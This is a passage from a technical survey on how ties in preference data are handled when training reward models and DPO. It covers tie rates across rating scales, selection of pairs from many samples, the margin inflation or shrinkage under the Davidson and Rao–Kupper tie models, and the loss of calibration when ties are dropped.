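Whether two responses tie depends heavily on the rating scale. If a judge uses level k for a share p_k of all responses, two randomly picked responses get the same score with probability

P(tie) = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²

The chance that two random responses tie is lowest, at 1/K, when the judge uses all K levels equally often. A five-point scale therefore produces ties in at least 20% of random pairs, and in more if most responses get a 4 or a 5.

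Gondara and colleagues measured the effect by having three language-model judges score the same 15,406 UltraFeedback responses in several formats. They tried accept-or-reject verdicts, two numerical scales, and a tournament, in which the judge compares every pair of responses to a prompt and each response's score is its average result. The ranges below cover the three judges.

| Format | Two random responses tie | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
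|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 40–47% |
| Tournament | 4–7% | 4–10% |

The scale from 0 to 100 removed fewer ties than its 101 levels would suggest. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the values, and between 75% and nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five. By the formula above, the scale was equivalent to about 7 to 10 equally used levels, compared with 3 to 4 for the five-point scale. The choice of judge affected the tie rate far less than the choice of format did.

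Averaging over aspects breaks many of the remaining ties. Four ratings from 1 to 5 have 17 possible averages, from 1.00 to 5.00 in steps of 0.25. If the judge used all five levels equally and rated the aspects independently, the chance of a tie would fall from 20% on a single aspect to 9.8% on the average. The real reduction is smaller because a response that does well on one aspect tends to do well on others. If all four ratings always agreed, averaging would remove no ties.

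The difference that splits a tie in this way may be very small. Two responses with the same overall score of 8.5 could have averages of 4.50 and 4.25 because GPT-4 gave one of them one point less for honesty. Binarization then treats them as a clear pair like any other.

Averaging can also create ties between very different responses. A reply with 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty has the same average as one with 3 and 5, if the other ratings match. Like an average of zero that conceals human disagreement in NVIDIA's data, this tie hides a large difference, and it depends on giving both aspects equal weight. *Helpful or Safe?* tested how much the weighting matters by rescoring 500 random pairs of binarized UltraFeedback with three other scorers. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a scorer trained on safety data agreed on only 45.2%.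 If these pairs had the tie rate of the H4 set, arbitrary winners of tied pairs would account for about 6 points of the general-purpose models' disagreement, so most of it must have other causes.

Some newer pipelines produce scores so fine that exact ties practically never occur. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, have a judge model rate the four aspects from 1 to 5, but they don't use the number it would print. They take the probabilities p_k that the model assigns to the five digits and calculate

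score = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

A response with a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5 scores 4.40. Another response with probabilities of 61% and 39% scores 4.39 and loses. With whole-number ratings, both would have received a 4. A filter for equal scores removes nothing from such data. To identify near-equal responses, a developer would have to choose a minimum gap.

A low tie rate also doesn't show that the judge can tell responses apart. The tournament in *The Format is the Filter* produced the fewest ties, yet for all three judges its scores agreed least with GPT-4's across the whole pool. Gondara and colleagues always showed the first-listed response first, and the judges were biased towards one position or the other. One of them, Nemotron, picked the first-listed response as the best in 67.5% of prompts with four candidates, where 25% would be expected. When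 comparing a response with an exact copy, Nemotron declared a tie only 42.3% of the time, while the other two judges did so at least 95% of the time. Many of Nemotron's clear pairs must have been near-equal responses that it separated by position.

### Keeping the best and the worst of many samples

When developers sample responses from the model they are training, a reward model usually scores them. The developers draw several responses to each prompt, take the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and train on that pair with DPO. Alibaba selected pairs this way for Qwen2 in 2024. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the conventional practice, typically with five samples per prompt.

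Reward scores are continuous, so nobody labels ties, but the selection removes close pairs more thoroughly than a tie filter would. For each prompt, the recipe keeps only the pair made of the best and worst samples, out of ten possible pairs with five samples or 19,900 with 200. Suppose the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two random samples then score within 0.5σ of each other 28% of the time. The best and worst of five are that close in fewer than one prompt in 200, and they are 2.3σ apart on average. With 200 samples, the average gap grows to about 5.5σ.

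These gaps are relative to the spread of scores for each prompt, and the spread varies. For two random prompts, Xiao and colleagues plot one reward model's scores for 400 responses, with standard deviations of 0.0042 and 0.0097. If a prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, nearly every response may be equally good, and any spread in the scores comes from quirks of the scorer. Matching the highest-scoring response with the lowest still produces a pair, perhaps with "green" preferred to "red". So the method removes close pairs only when the same prompt has a pair with a wider gap. Excluding the rainbow prompt would require a minimum gap in absolute score.

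### Which scores to pair

Xiao and colleagues found that sampling more responses per prompt did not steadily improve the conventional method, even though the chosen responses get better and the gaps get wider. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses to UltraFeedback prompts and trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the best and worst. They then measured the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, with a correction for answer length. For the instruction-tuned Llama, the results got worse with more samples.

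To find out why, the team sampled 200 responses per prompt and took the response nearest to each of seven points in the score distribution: the minimum, the maximum, the mean μ, and the points one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They trained each of the four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, which produced 84 trained models. The table shows the win rates, in percent, when the chosen response is always the maximum and the rejected response's score gets closer to it.

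| Rejected response | Llama base | Llama instruct | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| μ − 2σ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| μ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| μ + σ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| μ + 2σ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

All four models did best when the rejected response scored two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ), which made it a bad answer but not the worst of 200. This beat using the lowest-scoring response by 5 points for the instruction-tuned Llama and by less than 1 for the instruction-tuned Mistral. Among the pairings Xiao and colleagues tracked, training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses also gave the lowest training loss, which they read as a sign of overfitting.

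The quality of the chosen response mattered a great deal, as well as the size of the gap. For the instruction-tuned Llama, pairing a chosen response at μ + 2σ with a rejected one at μ gave 47.8%, while pairing μ with μ − 2σ gave 38.8%, although both gaps are two standard deviations. Widening the gap beyond a moderate distance added little. Moving the rejected response in the first pair down to μ − 2σ doubled the gap but raised the result only to 48.2%.

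The closest pairs, in the bottom row of the table, have the lowest figure in every column. With 200 samples, the maximum lies on average about 2.7σ above the mean, so the responses in these pairs are only about 0.7σ apart. The training loss for these pairs hardly fell, and Xiao and colleagues assume that the models could not tell the two responses apart. This is good evidence against presenting near-equal responses to DPO as a win and a loss. The experiment didn't include the same pairs with a half label, or a mixture of close and wide pairs, so it doesn't show whether close pairs would be useful with a label that fits them.

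Xiao and colleagues propose a simple fix, which is to use the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. The worst of five stands in for μ − 2σ. Under a normal distribution, its score averages only about 1.2σ below the mean, but the results in the table suggest that the exact position between μ − 2σ and μ matters little, at least for Llama. With this rule, more samples mostly did improve the results. With 400 samples, the instruction-tuned Llama reached a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% when the pair was the best and worst of all 400. The fix still leaves out almost all close pairs.

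### Choosing pairs before anyone scores them

Finding the best and worst of many responses requires scoring all of them. Some recent recipes avoid this by predicting which two responses will differ most. Melikidze and colleagues generate responses from 30 models and keep a running estimate of each response's reward, with an upper and a lower bound. One of their methods, DeltaUCB, picks the two responses with the largest possible gap, measured from the upper bound of one to the lower bound of the other, and sends only those two to the judge. Pairs that the estimates confidently place close together are never labeled, so they can't be counted in any tie rate.

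Another shortcut, which needs no judge, is to give each prompt to a large and a small model from the same family, such as the versions of Qwen 3 with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and mark the large model's response as chosen. Melikidze and colleagues cite Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models from 2025, as models trained this way. The large model's answer to a difficult mathematics problem will usually be much better, but the small model may answer an easy question just as well, and its answer is still marked as rejected. Since no one scores the two responses, these ties can't be identified from the data. The chosen response in a tie always comes from the large model, so training consistently favors whatever distinguishes that model's style from the small one's.

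## What dropping ties does to learned reward margins

In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward margin between two responses determines the share of comparisons each one wins. Dropping ties changes the share that training has to match, so it can also change the margin. Depending on how labellers decide that a pair is tied, the learned margin may stay the same, grow by half, or triple.

### The log of wins over losses

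Suppose many labels bear on the same two responses, or on pairs so alike that a reward model gives them all the same margin m. Response 1 wins a share w of the comparisons, loses a share l and ties in the remaining share t. If the developer drops the ties, the average loss over what is left is

loss = −[w log σ(m) + l log σ(−m)] / (w + l)

The slope of this loss is σ(m) − w/(w + l). The loss is therefore lowest where the predicted chance of winning equals the share of wins among untied comparisons, which gives

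m = log(w / l)

The tie share has no place in this formula. A response with 40 wins, 10 losses and 50 ties gets the same margin, 1.39, as one with 80 wins, 20 losses and no ties. With half labels, every tie adds half a win to each side, and the margin becomes

m = log[(w + t/2) / (l + t/2)]

The response with 50 ties then gets a margin of only 0.62, while the other keeps its 1.39.

Real datasets usually have one label per pair, and a single win with no losses makes log(w / l) infinite. Butler and Whelan give the general condition, which goes back to Ford in 1957: a Bradley–Terry fit has finite scores only if the items cannot be split into two groups where one group won every comparison with the other. Ties prevent infinite scores. With three wins, no losses and seven ties, the margin is infinite without the ties, but 1.24 under Davidson's model with ν = 1, 0.69 under Rao and Kupper's with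 θ = 3, and 0.62 with half labels. In a reward model, margins stay finite mainly because one network has to fit many pairs at once and training stops early. The formulas therefore describe the target of training over many similar pairs, and the margin on any single pair can differ.

### Two models of ties, two answers

Under Davidson's model, the ratio of wins to losses is exp(d), where d is the true margin between two responses. A Bradley–Terry fit to the untied comparisons therefore recovers d without bias, however many ties are dropped.

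In the Rao–Kupper model, the same ratio gives

m = log[(1 + θ exp(d)) / (1 + θ exp(−d))]

For θ > 1 and a positive d, the learned margin is always larger than d. When d is near zero, it is too large by a factor of 2θ/(1 + θ), which is 1.33 for θ = 2, 1.5 for θ = 3 and close to 2 for very large θ. For widely separated responses, the difference between the learned margin and d approaches log θ, which is 1.10 for θ = 3.

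At a true margin of 1, the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3 gives 47.5% wins, 41.5% ties and 10.9% losses. The learned margin is log(0.475/0.109) = 1.47 if the ties are dropped and 0.77 if each tie is counted as half a win and half a loss. The Davidson model with ν = 1 gives 38.7% wins, 47.0% ties and 14.3% losses, and the learned margins are 1.00 without the ties and 0.50 with half labels. The table repeats the calculation for other margins.

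| True margin | Davidson, ties dropped | Davidson, half labels | Rao–Kupper, ties dropped | Rao–Kupper, half labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.80 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 5.05 | 3.51 |

The difference comes from which comparisons become ties. At a margin of 1, Davidson's model turns 47% of both wins and losses into ties, so the ratio of wins to losses stays the same. In the Rao–Kupper model, the worse response wins only if random noise exceeds the true margin plus the tie threshold. The threshold therefore turns 59% of losses into ties but only 35% of wins, and the remaining comparisons suggest a larger margin than the true one.

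### How a tie comes about

How a dataset's ties arose partly determines which of these models fits it. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* (2026), a statistical paper on ratings and comparisons, proves that ties have Davidson's form if a judge rates each response separately on a two-level scale and the two ratings are independent. The tie parameter ν then differs from pair to pair, but this does no harm because ν cancels out of the ratio.

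For example, suppose a judge accepts one response with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. The first wins if the judge accepts it and rejects the other, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. It loses with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the remaining 74% are ties. The log of the win-to-loss ratio is 0.81, exactly the difference between the two responses' log-odds of acceptance, so dropping the ties doesn't change the margin.

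Dropping ties also removes the effect of the judge's strictness. A stricter judge, whose log-odds of accepting either response are 2 lower, accepts the two responses about 55% and 35% of the time, and dropping ties still gives a margin of 0.81. With half labels, the margin would be 0.20 for the lenient judge and 0.40 for the strict one, although the responses are the same. This is an argument for dropping ties when they come from separate accept-or-reject verdicts, but it doesn't carry over exactly to scales with more levels.

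Filters on graded preferences resemble the Rao–Kupper model more closely. For Llama 3, Meta dropped the two lower grades and so kept only pairs whose perceived difference exceeded a cut-off, which corresponds to the model's threshold. If half of all truly equal pairs fall below the cut-off and the noise is logistic, θ is 3 and the Rao–Kupper columns in the table apply. Dropping more grades raises θ, which increases the excess.

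NVIDIA's filter for HelpSteer2-Preference can enlarge margins more than either tie model allows. Suppose every annotator of a pair would call one response or the other "slightly better", and each independently favours response 1 with odds of exp(d). With three votes, the filter keeps only unanimous pairs. The odds of three votes for response 1 against three for response 2 are exp(d)³ = exp(3d), so the learned margin is three times that of a single vote. If 70% of people prefer a response, which is a margin of 0.85, the surviving labels favour it 93% of the time and the learned margin is 2.54. Pairs on which annotators also use the stronger grades follow a more complicated rule.

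### Forced choice pulls margins towards zero

The best-known theoretical result about ties in reward learning concerns a different treatment. Liu and colleagues assume that true preferences follow the Rao–Kupper model but that labellers have no tie option and break ties at random. Nobody drops anything. The Bradley–Terry fit then has to match the probability of a win plus half the probability of a tie, the same target as with half labels. Under this assumption they prove that even with unlimited data the learned margin is

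m = d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(−d))]

The logarithm on the right is the bias. It always has the opposite sign to d, so forced choice shrinks margins. Its size never exceeds log[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.51 for θ = 3, 0.96 for θ = 5 and 1.62 for θ = 10.

Liu and colleagues summarize the result as the bias from "disregarding ties", which is easy to misread as dropping them. Dropping them has the opposite effect under the same model. At d = 1 and θ = 3, forced choice makes the margin 0.23 too small, while dropping ties makes it 0.47 too large.

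The limit on the bias also depends on the Rao–Kupper model. If ties follow Davidson's model and labellers split them at random, the same argument gives

m = log[(exp(d/2) + ν) / (exp(−d/2) + ν)]

With ν = 1 this simplifies to d/2. Forced choice then halves every margin, and the shortfall grows without limit as responses move apart.

In a simulation with a known reward function, Liu and colleagues trained two copies of a network, one with the Rao–Kupper loss on data with ties and the other with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same data with ties replaced by random winners. The Bradley–Terry copy's margins were further from the true margins than the Rao–Kupper copy's, by an average of 0.021 at θ = 2, 0.024 at θ = 5 and 0.035 at θ = 10. These gaps are in the predicted direction but much smaller than the limits on the bias, which are 0.22, 0.96 and 1.62. Small true margins would partly explain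 this, because the bias shrinks with the margin.

They also propose a correction that removes the bias term from the loss, and they tested it on Anthropic's HH data. The correction assumes that every tie stays in the dataset with a randomly picked winner. HH doesn't quite fit this assumption, because Anthropic had removed the comparisons with the weakest preferences. That filter works like a threshold and would enlarge margins by itself. Some randomly labeled ties must still have got through, and these shrink margins. The two effects therefore partly cancel, and we can't tell which is larger without the removed comparisons.

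A similar correction exists for data with the ties removed. If the Rao–Kupper model holds, training on the untied pairs with the model's win probability conditional on no tie, in place of σ(m), recovers the true margin. But this requires θ, and the simplest way to estimate θ is from the tie rate, which can't be computed from a file without ties.

### Too large compared with what?

If a tie counts as half a win for each response, dropping ties moves the reward margin further from zero, unless wins and losses are equal or there are no ties. With w wins, l losses and t ties, the margin without ties is log(w / l), and the half-label margin is log[(w + t/2) / (l + t/2)]. Adding the same positive amount to the top and bottom of a ratio moves the ratio closer to one, and so moves its logarithm closer to zero. This result doesn't depend on a model of ties.

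Medical statisticians know this problem from trials that compare each treated patient with each control patient. The *win ratio* is wins divided by losses, ignoring ties, while the *win odds* count each tie as half a win and half a loss. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* reports that the treatment in TRILUMINATE, a heart-valve trial, had 11,348 wins, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties. The win ratio is 1.48 and the win odds are 1.28, which correspond to reward margins (log odds) of 0.40 and 0.24.

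The gap can be much wider when most comparisons are ties. *Win statistics applied to registry-based randomized clinical trials* covers five trials in which between 75% and 92% of comparisons were ties. In the IAMI trial, with 88% ties, the win ratio, which leaves out ties, was 1.40, while the win odds, which counts each tie as half a win for each side, was 1.04. Leaving out the ties made the treatment look far more effective, but the p-value was 0.04 for both measures, so the evidence that it works was no stronger.

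Dropping ties also widens the measured lead between chatbots. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) took pairs of models with at least 200 untied votes on Chatbot Arena and measured the lead as the winner's share of votes minus one half. At the 10th percentile, where models are close, the lead was 13.3 percentage points with ties dropped and 10.5 points with each tie counted as half a vote for each model. For any pair, counting ties this way multiplies the lead without ties by 1 − t, where t is the tie rate. The two percentiles therefore suggest a tie rate of about 21%, and Lee found a median tie rate of 21.1% among close pairs, compared with 11.4% among all pairs in the sample.

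Lee calls the analysis without ties a best case, while *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* calls the effect overestimated. Each description depends on what the margin is meant to measure. If it is meant to predict which response people choose when they do choose, log(w / l) is correct by definition, and half labels make the margin too small. If it is meant to summarize all users, counting an indifferent user as half a vote for each side, the half-label margin is correct and dropping ties makes it too large. If it is meant to recover the underlying scores of a tie model, the answer depends on which model holds. Under Davidson's model, dropping ties gives the correct margin and half labels do not. Under Rao and Kupper's, dropping ties makes the margin too large and half labels make it too small.

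### One score has to serve every pair

So far each pair has had its own margin, but a reward model gives each response a single score, and those scores determine all the margins. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that, in general, the Bradley–Terry fit minimizes the average KL divergence between the preference probabilities in the recorded data and those of the model, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If some set of scores reproduces all the recorded probabilities, the fit finds it, and otherwise it settles on a compromise between them.

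After ties are dropped, a single set of scores can still fit the data exactly under Davidson's model, but not under the Rao–Kupper model. If three responses have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, the Rao–Kupper data without ties give a margin of 1.47 for each neighbouring pair, or a total of 2.94 between the best and the worst, but comparing those two directly gives 2.80. If the developer collected equally many comparisons of each pair before dropping ties, the fitted margins are 1.44 for each neighbouring pair and 2.88 between the best and the worst. Dropping ties also changes how much each pair counts in the fit, because it removes 42% of the comparisons between neighbours but only 25% of those between the best and the worst.

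The limit of log θ on the excess holds only for a pair that labellers compare directly. Suppose eleven responses are ranked by true reward, with a gap of 0.5 between neighbours, and labellers compare only neighbours. With θ = 3, each learned gap grows to about 0.75, so the learned margin between the top and bottom responses is about 7.5. The true margin is 5, and a direct comparison would give about 6.1. Training data made up mostly of close pairs can therefore inflate large margins as well.

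Uneven inflation of the margins can even change the ranking. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three items in which the log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is small. A beats both of the others, but a Bradley–Terry fit with equal weights ranks B above A because the margin between B and C is so large. The fitted scores are 8ε/3 for A, 10ε/3 for B and 0 for C.

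Ties can produce the same reversal if labellers use them more readily for some pairs. Suppose the true scores are 0.85 for A, 0.80 for B and 0 for C. Labellers often call B and C tied because their wording is so similar, with θ = 3, but never report a tie in comparisons with A. Dropping the ties raises the log-odds of B over C from 0.80 to 1.18 and doesn't change the log-odds for the other two pairs. The fitted scores are then about 0.95 for A and 0.99 for B, which puts B above A. The reversal requires a tie threshold that differs between pairs and two responses with close true scores, so it should affect fine distinctions far more than clear ones.

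### When larger margins change the trained model

If dropping ties multiplies all margins by the same number, every ranking stays the same, so a developer who uses the reward model to pick the best of sixteen answers will still pick the same one. But a filter with a fixed minimum margin can accept different pairs. Under the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3, a filter that requires a learned margin of at least 1 accepts pairs with a true margin as low as 0.67.

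In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the size of the reward margins directly affects the resulting policy. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the standard formula for the policy that best trades reward against the penalty. Under that policy, each response's probability is proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Multiplying every reward by 1.5 therefore has the same effect as dividing β by 1.5. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point to increase reward.

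For two responses with a true reward margin of 0.1 and β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the better response by e, or about 2.7. If ties follow the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3 and the developer drops them, the learned margin rises to 0.15 and the factor to 4.5. Counting each tie as half a win for each response instead lowers the margin to 0.075 and the factor to 2.1. Chen and colleagues show that the ideal DPO model multiplies the starting odds between two responses by the preference odds in the data raised to the power 1/β, so inflated preference odds also move a DPO model further.

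If dropping ties inflates all reward margins by the same factor, developers can compensate by tuning β through trial and error, since a reward model with larger margins will do best at a larger β. But an experiment that trains with and without ties at the same fixed β changes the effective strength of the penalty as well as the dataset.

A single β can't correct for margin inflation that varies between prompts. If labellers often declare ties on requests for a short poem (θ = 5) but hardly ever on arithmetic, small margins grow by two thirds on the poems and stay about the same on the arithmetic. The penalty is then effectively weakest on the prompts where labellers found it hardest to pick a winner.

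Some reinforcement learning algorithms cancel the scale of the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The division cancels any factor common to all responses to a prompt, because that factor multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this for rewards of zero and one. In the usual version of GRPO, which adds the KL penalty separately, inflated margins therefore have no effect if the inflation is uniform within each prompt, but versions that omit the division don't cancel the scale.

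There are good reasons not to divide by the standard deviation when the rewards come from a reward model. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that if all responses in a group have nearly the same true quality, their scores differ mostly by noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies that noise. In an experiment with a Bradley–Terry style reward, removing the division improved both the win rates and the diversity of the answers. Removing it protects near-equal responses from exaggerated updates, but also makes the size of the learned margins matter again.

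Scale also matters when a developer adds several rewards. Suppose one response is better by 1.0 on helpfulness and another is better by 1.2 on safety. With correct margins, the safer response has the higher total. If the developer trained only the helpfulness model on data without ties, its margin may have grown to 1.47, which would make the more helpful response's total higher by 0.27. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that GRPO doesn't prevent such reversals when it normalizes only the sum. Normalizing each reward separately before adding them removes the scales, but also any information in them about which difference matters more.

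### How much information the ties contained

Chen and colleagues quote a complaint by Rao and Kupper from 1967, that a model with no room for ties does not make full use of the information in the "no-preference class". One can calculate how much goes to waste. *Fisher information* measures how sharply the probabilities of the outcomes change with the margin:

I(d) = (dw/dd)²/w + (dl/dd)²/l + (dt/dd)²/t

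If each comparison carries twice as much information, half as many comparisons give the same precision. When ties are dropped, the information per original comparison is the information in an untied comparison times the share of comparisons that remain. The calculation below assumes that the tie parameter is known, which is reasonable if a large dataset shares one parameter.

At d = 1, Davidson's model with ν = 1 gives 0.118 units of information per comparison with the ties and 0.104 without them, so dropping 47% of the labels loses only 11% of the information. In the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3, dropping 42% of the labels reduces the information by 35%, from 0.273 to 0.178. To make up for the loss, a developer would have to collect 13% more comparisons in the Davidson case and 54% more in the Rao–Kupper case.

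| True margin | Davidson: labels lost | Davidson: information lost | Rao–Kupper: labels lost | Rao–Kupper: information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 3% | 48% | 11% |
| 1 | 47% | 11% | 42% | 35% |
| 2 | 39% | 35% | 25% | 70% |

Ties are most common between nearly equal responses, where they give the least information about the margin. In both models, the probability of a tie is the same for margins d and −d, so its curve is flat at d = 0 and a tie doesn't show which response is slightly better. When responses are clearly unequal, wins by the better one are so common that they reveal little about the exact margin, while an occasional tie is good evidence that the margin is not huge. Rao and Kupper's complaint is therefore strongest for the pairs that produce the fewest ties.

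Because of the same symmetry, a tie never favours either response. Lee concludes that ties provide no directional information, which is correct for the question of which of two chatbots is better. For the close models at the 10th percentile, he estimates that reliable detection takes 186 votes if ties are dropped and 300 if they count as half votes. The second figure is too high because it comes from a formula for votes that are all wins or losses, and counting ties as half votes reduces the variance. With the actual variance, one needs about 235 votes. At a tie rate of 21%, one would also have to collect about 235 votes to get 186 untied ones, so keeping the ties neither helps nor hurts in this test.

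If a dataset started as ratings, converting them to preference pairs loses some information before anyone drops a tie. *Covariate-dependent Joint Modeling of Multivariate Ordinal Preferences* proves, under its own rating model, that replacing ratings with a ranking always loses Fisher information when there are three or more rating levels, even if the ranking keeps every tie. For example, ratings of 1 and 4 produce the same untied pair as ratings of 3 and 4.

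Ties between equal responses can rule out large margins even though the Fisher information at d = 0 is zero, because that value describes only how well the data distinguish a margin of zero from margins right next to it. Under the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 3, a tie is about twice as likely at a margin of 0 as at a margin of 2, so ten ties in a row favour a margin of 0 by a factor of about 1,200. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, the factor is only about 11. If labellers tie on every comparison of two responses, dropping the ties removes all the direct evidence that their scores should be close. The margin between them then depends on what the reward model has learned from other pairs, and *Reward Lightning* reports that plain Bradley–Terry training often gives tied pairs sizeable margins.

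## Calibration, and why accuracy scores miss its loss

A reward model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often people prefer each response. For example, among pairs where it gives the first response a 70% chance of being preferred, people should prefer that response about 70% of the time. A model can be far too confident and still rank every pair correctly, because the ranking depends only on which response scores higher. Most tests of reward models check only the ranking, so they can't show whether training without ties has made a model overconfident.

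### Right order, wrong confidence

Suppose 100 people compare two replies and 70 prefer the first. The table shows the predictions of four possible reward models for this pair. The last column gives each model's cross-entropy, the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over the 100 choices.

| Reward margin | Predicted chance for the first reply | Order | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Undecided | 0.69 |
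| 0.85 | 70% | Right | 0.61 |
| 2.94 | 95% | Right | 0.93 |
| 6.91 | 99.9% | Right | 2.07 |

The last three models have the same accuracy score, although only the one that predicts 70% is calibrated. The model that predicts 95% has a higher loss than the one that predicts 50%, because 30 people chose the reply it gave a 5% chance. At large margins, each extra point of margin raises the loss by about 0.3, the share of people who disagree with the model.

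If people can also report a tie, calibration depends on whether ties are counted as half votes or dropped. Suppose 98 people have no preference and two prefer the first reply. That reply's share is 51% if ties count as half votes and 100% if they are dropped. Training only on the clear preferences pushes a model's prediction toward 100%.

### What a tie label adds

Half labels are one case of a more general scheme. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* allows any labels from 0 to 1 and assumes only that, for every pair, the labels average out to the share of the public that prefers the first response. The paper calls this assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after a contest Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds and the actual weight was 1,198.

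If 80% of the public prefers the first response, labels of 0 and 1 meet this condition when 80% of them are 1. With a tie option, 60% wins for the first response and 40% ties also meet it, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The average loss is lowest at a predicted chance of 80% in both cases, but the labels with ties have a variance of 0.06, compared with 0.16 for the labels of 0 and 1, so the same number of them gives a more reliable estimate.

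The paper proves a general result of this kind using *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how easily a class of models can fit random noise. If labels are correct on average, allowing them to take values between 0 and 1 never increases this complexity. It therefore never loosens the standard bound on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. The proof also covers DPO.

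Dropping ties breaks the condition the proof depends on. In the example, the remaining labels are all wins for the first response, so their average rises from 0.8 to 1 and no finite margin minimizes the loss.

The condition can also fail when a developer keeps the ties. Labellers don't know what share of the public would agree with them, and if they all call a 60–40 pair a tie, the labels average 0.5 instead of 0.6. The paper suggests defining the grades numerically in the instructions, for example by telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. The developer could then use 0.75 as the training target.

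### A reward model in place of the public

Measuring calibration requires knowing what share of people prefer each response, but most datasets have only one label per pair. The ordinal-feedback paper therefore used a strong reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, as a stand-in for the public. The model ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, and its developers had trained it on the same collection of about 77,000 preference pairs that the paper used.

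The stand-in had the best accuracy score of the reward models, but its predictions were too extreme to resemble human opinion. Most were close to 100%, while many preferences in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 are weak. The team divided all the stand-in's margins by 20/3, a cut of 85%, which moved the most common predictions to between 60% and 70%. A pair at 65% after this step had been at 98% before it. The original predictions may have been too extreme partly because the stand-in was scoring pairs it had been trained on.

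The team then drew a label for each pair. If the stand-in gave a response an 80% chance, the label was a win for that response with probability 0.6 and a tie with probability 0.4. About half of all labels were ties. The team used these pairs to build training sets of 32,768 pairs each, with different shares of ties. They then trained two small reward models on these sets, based on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, using half labels for the ties.

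The table gives the cross-entropy against the stand-in's probabilities and two accuracy figures in percent, one for held-out pairs from the same collection and one for RewardBench.

| Share of ties | Llama: loss | Llama: held-out / RewardBench | Gemma: loss | Gemma: held-out / RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.04 | 92.2 / 76.6 | 6.48 | 93.6 / 83.2 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 93.4 / 76.7 | 0.60 | 94.7 / 84.9 |
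| 50% | 0.42 | 93.4 / 75.5 | 0.58 | 95.3 / 82.8 |
| 75% | 0.53 | 92.7 / 77.5 | 0.61 | 95.2 / 82.4 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 34.3 / 44.2 | 0.69 | 48.1 / 49.3 |

Replacing a quarter of the clear pairs with ties cut the loss by two thirds for Llama and by nine tenths for Gemma. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.7 points. For Llama, the accuracy gains are no larger than the variation between training runs, while the drop in loss is about twenty times that variation. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have found little reason to keep the ties.

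A loss of 6.48 implies that Gemma's margins averaged more than 20. About half of the labels were ties, so the stand-in must have assigned its preferred response a probability of about 75% on average. At that level, a correctly ordered pair adds about a quarter of its margin to the loss. A margin of 20 assigns the other response a probability of less than one in 400 million, while the stand-in would typically assign it one in four.

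Trained only on ties, both models ended at a loss of 0.69 (log 2), which is what a model gets by giving each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. A tie indicates that two responses should score alike but not what makes a response good, so the easiest way for a model to fit ties is to give every response the same score.

Gemma's other results are close to what the theory predicts. The labels average out to the stand-in's probabilities only in the training set with 50% ties, because only that set has the mix of labels that the sampling rule produces. The labels are too one-sided with fewer ties and too even with more. For a pair that the stand-in gives a probability of 75%, the expected loss is 0.62 with 25% ties, 0.56 with 50% and 0.60 with 75%. Gemma's losses were 0.60, 0.58 and 0.61.

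Llama's losses don't fit this pattern. In another of the paper's experiments, even models trained directly on the stand-in's probabilities had a loss of about 0.57, so Llama's loss of 0.33 must be on a different scale. Llama's losses can be compared with one another, but not with Gemma's or with those in the paper's other results table.

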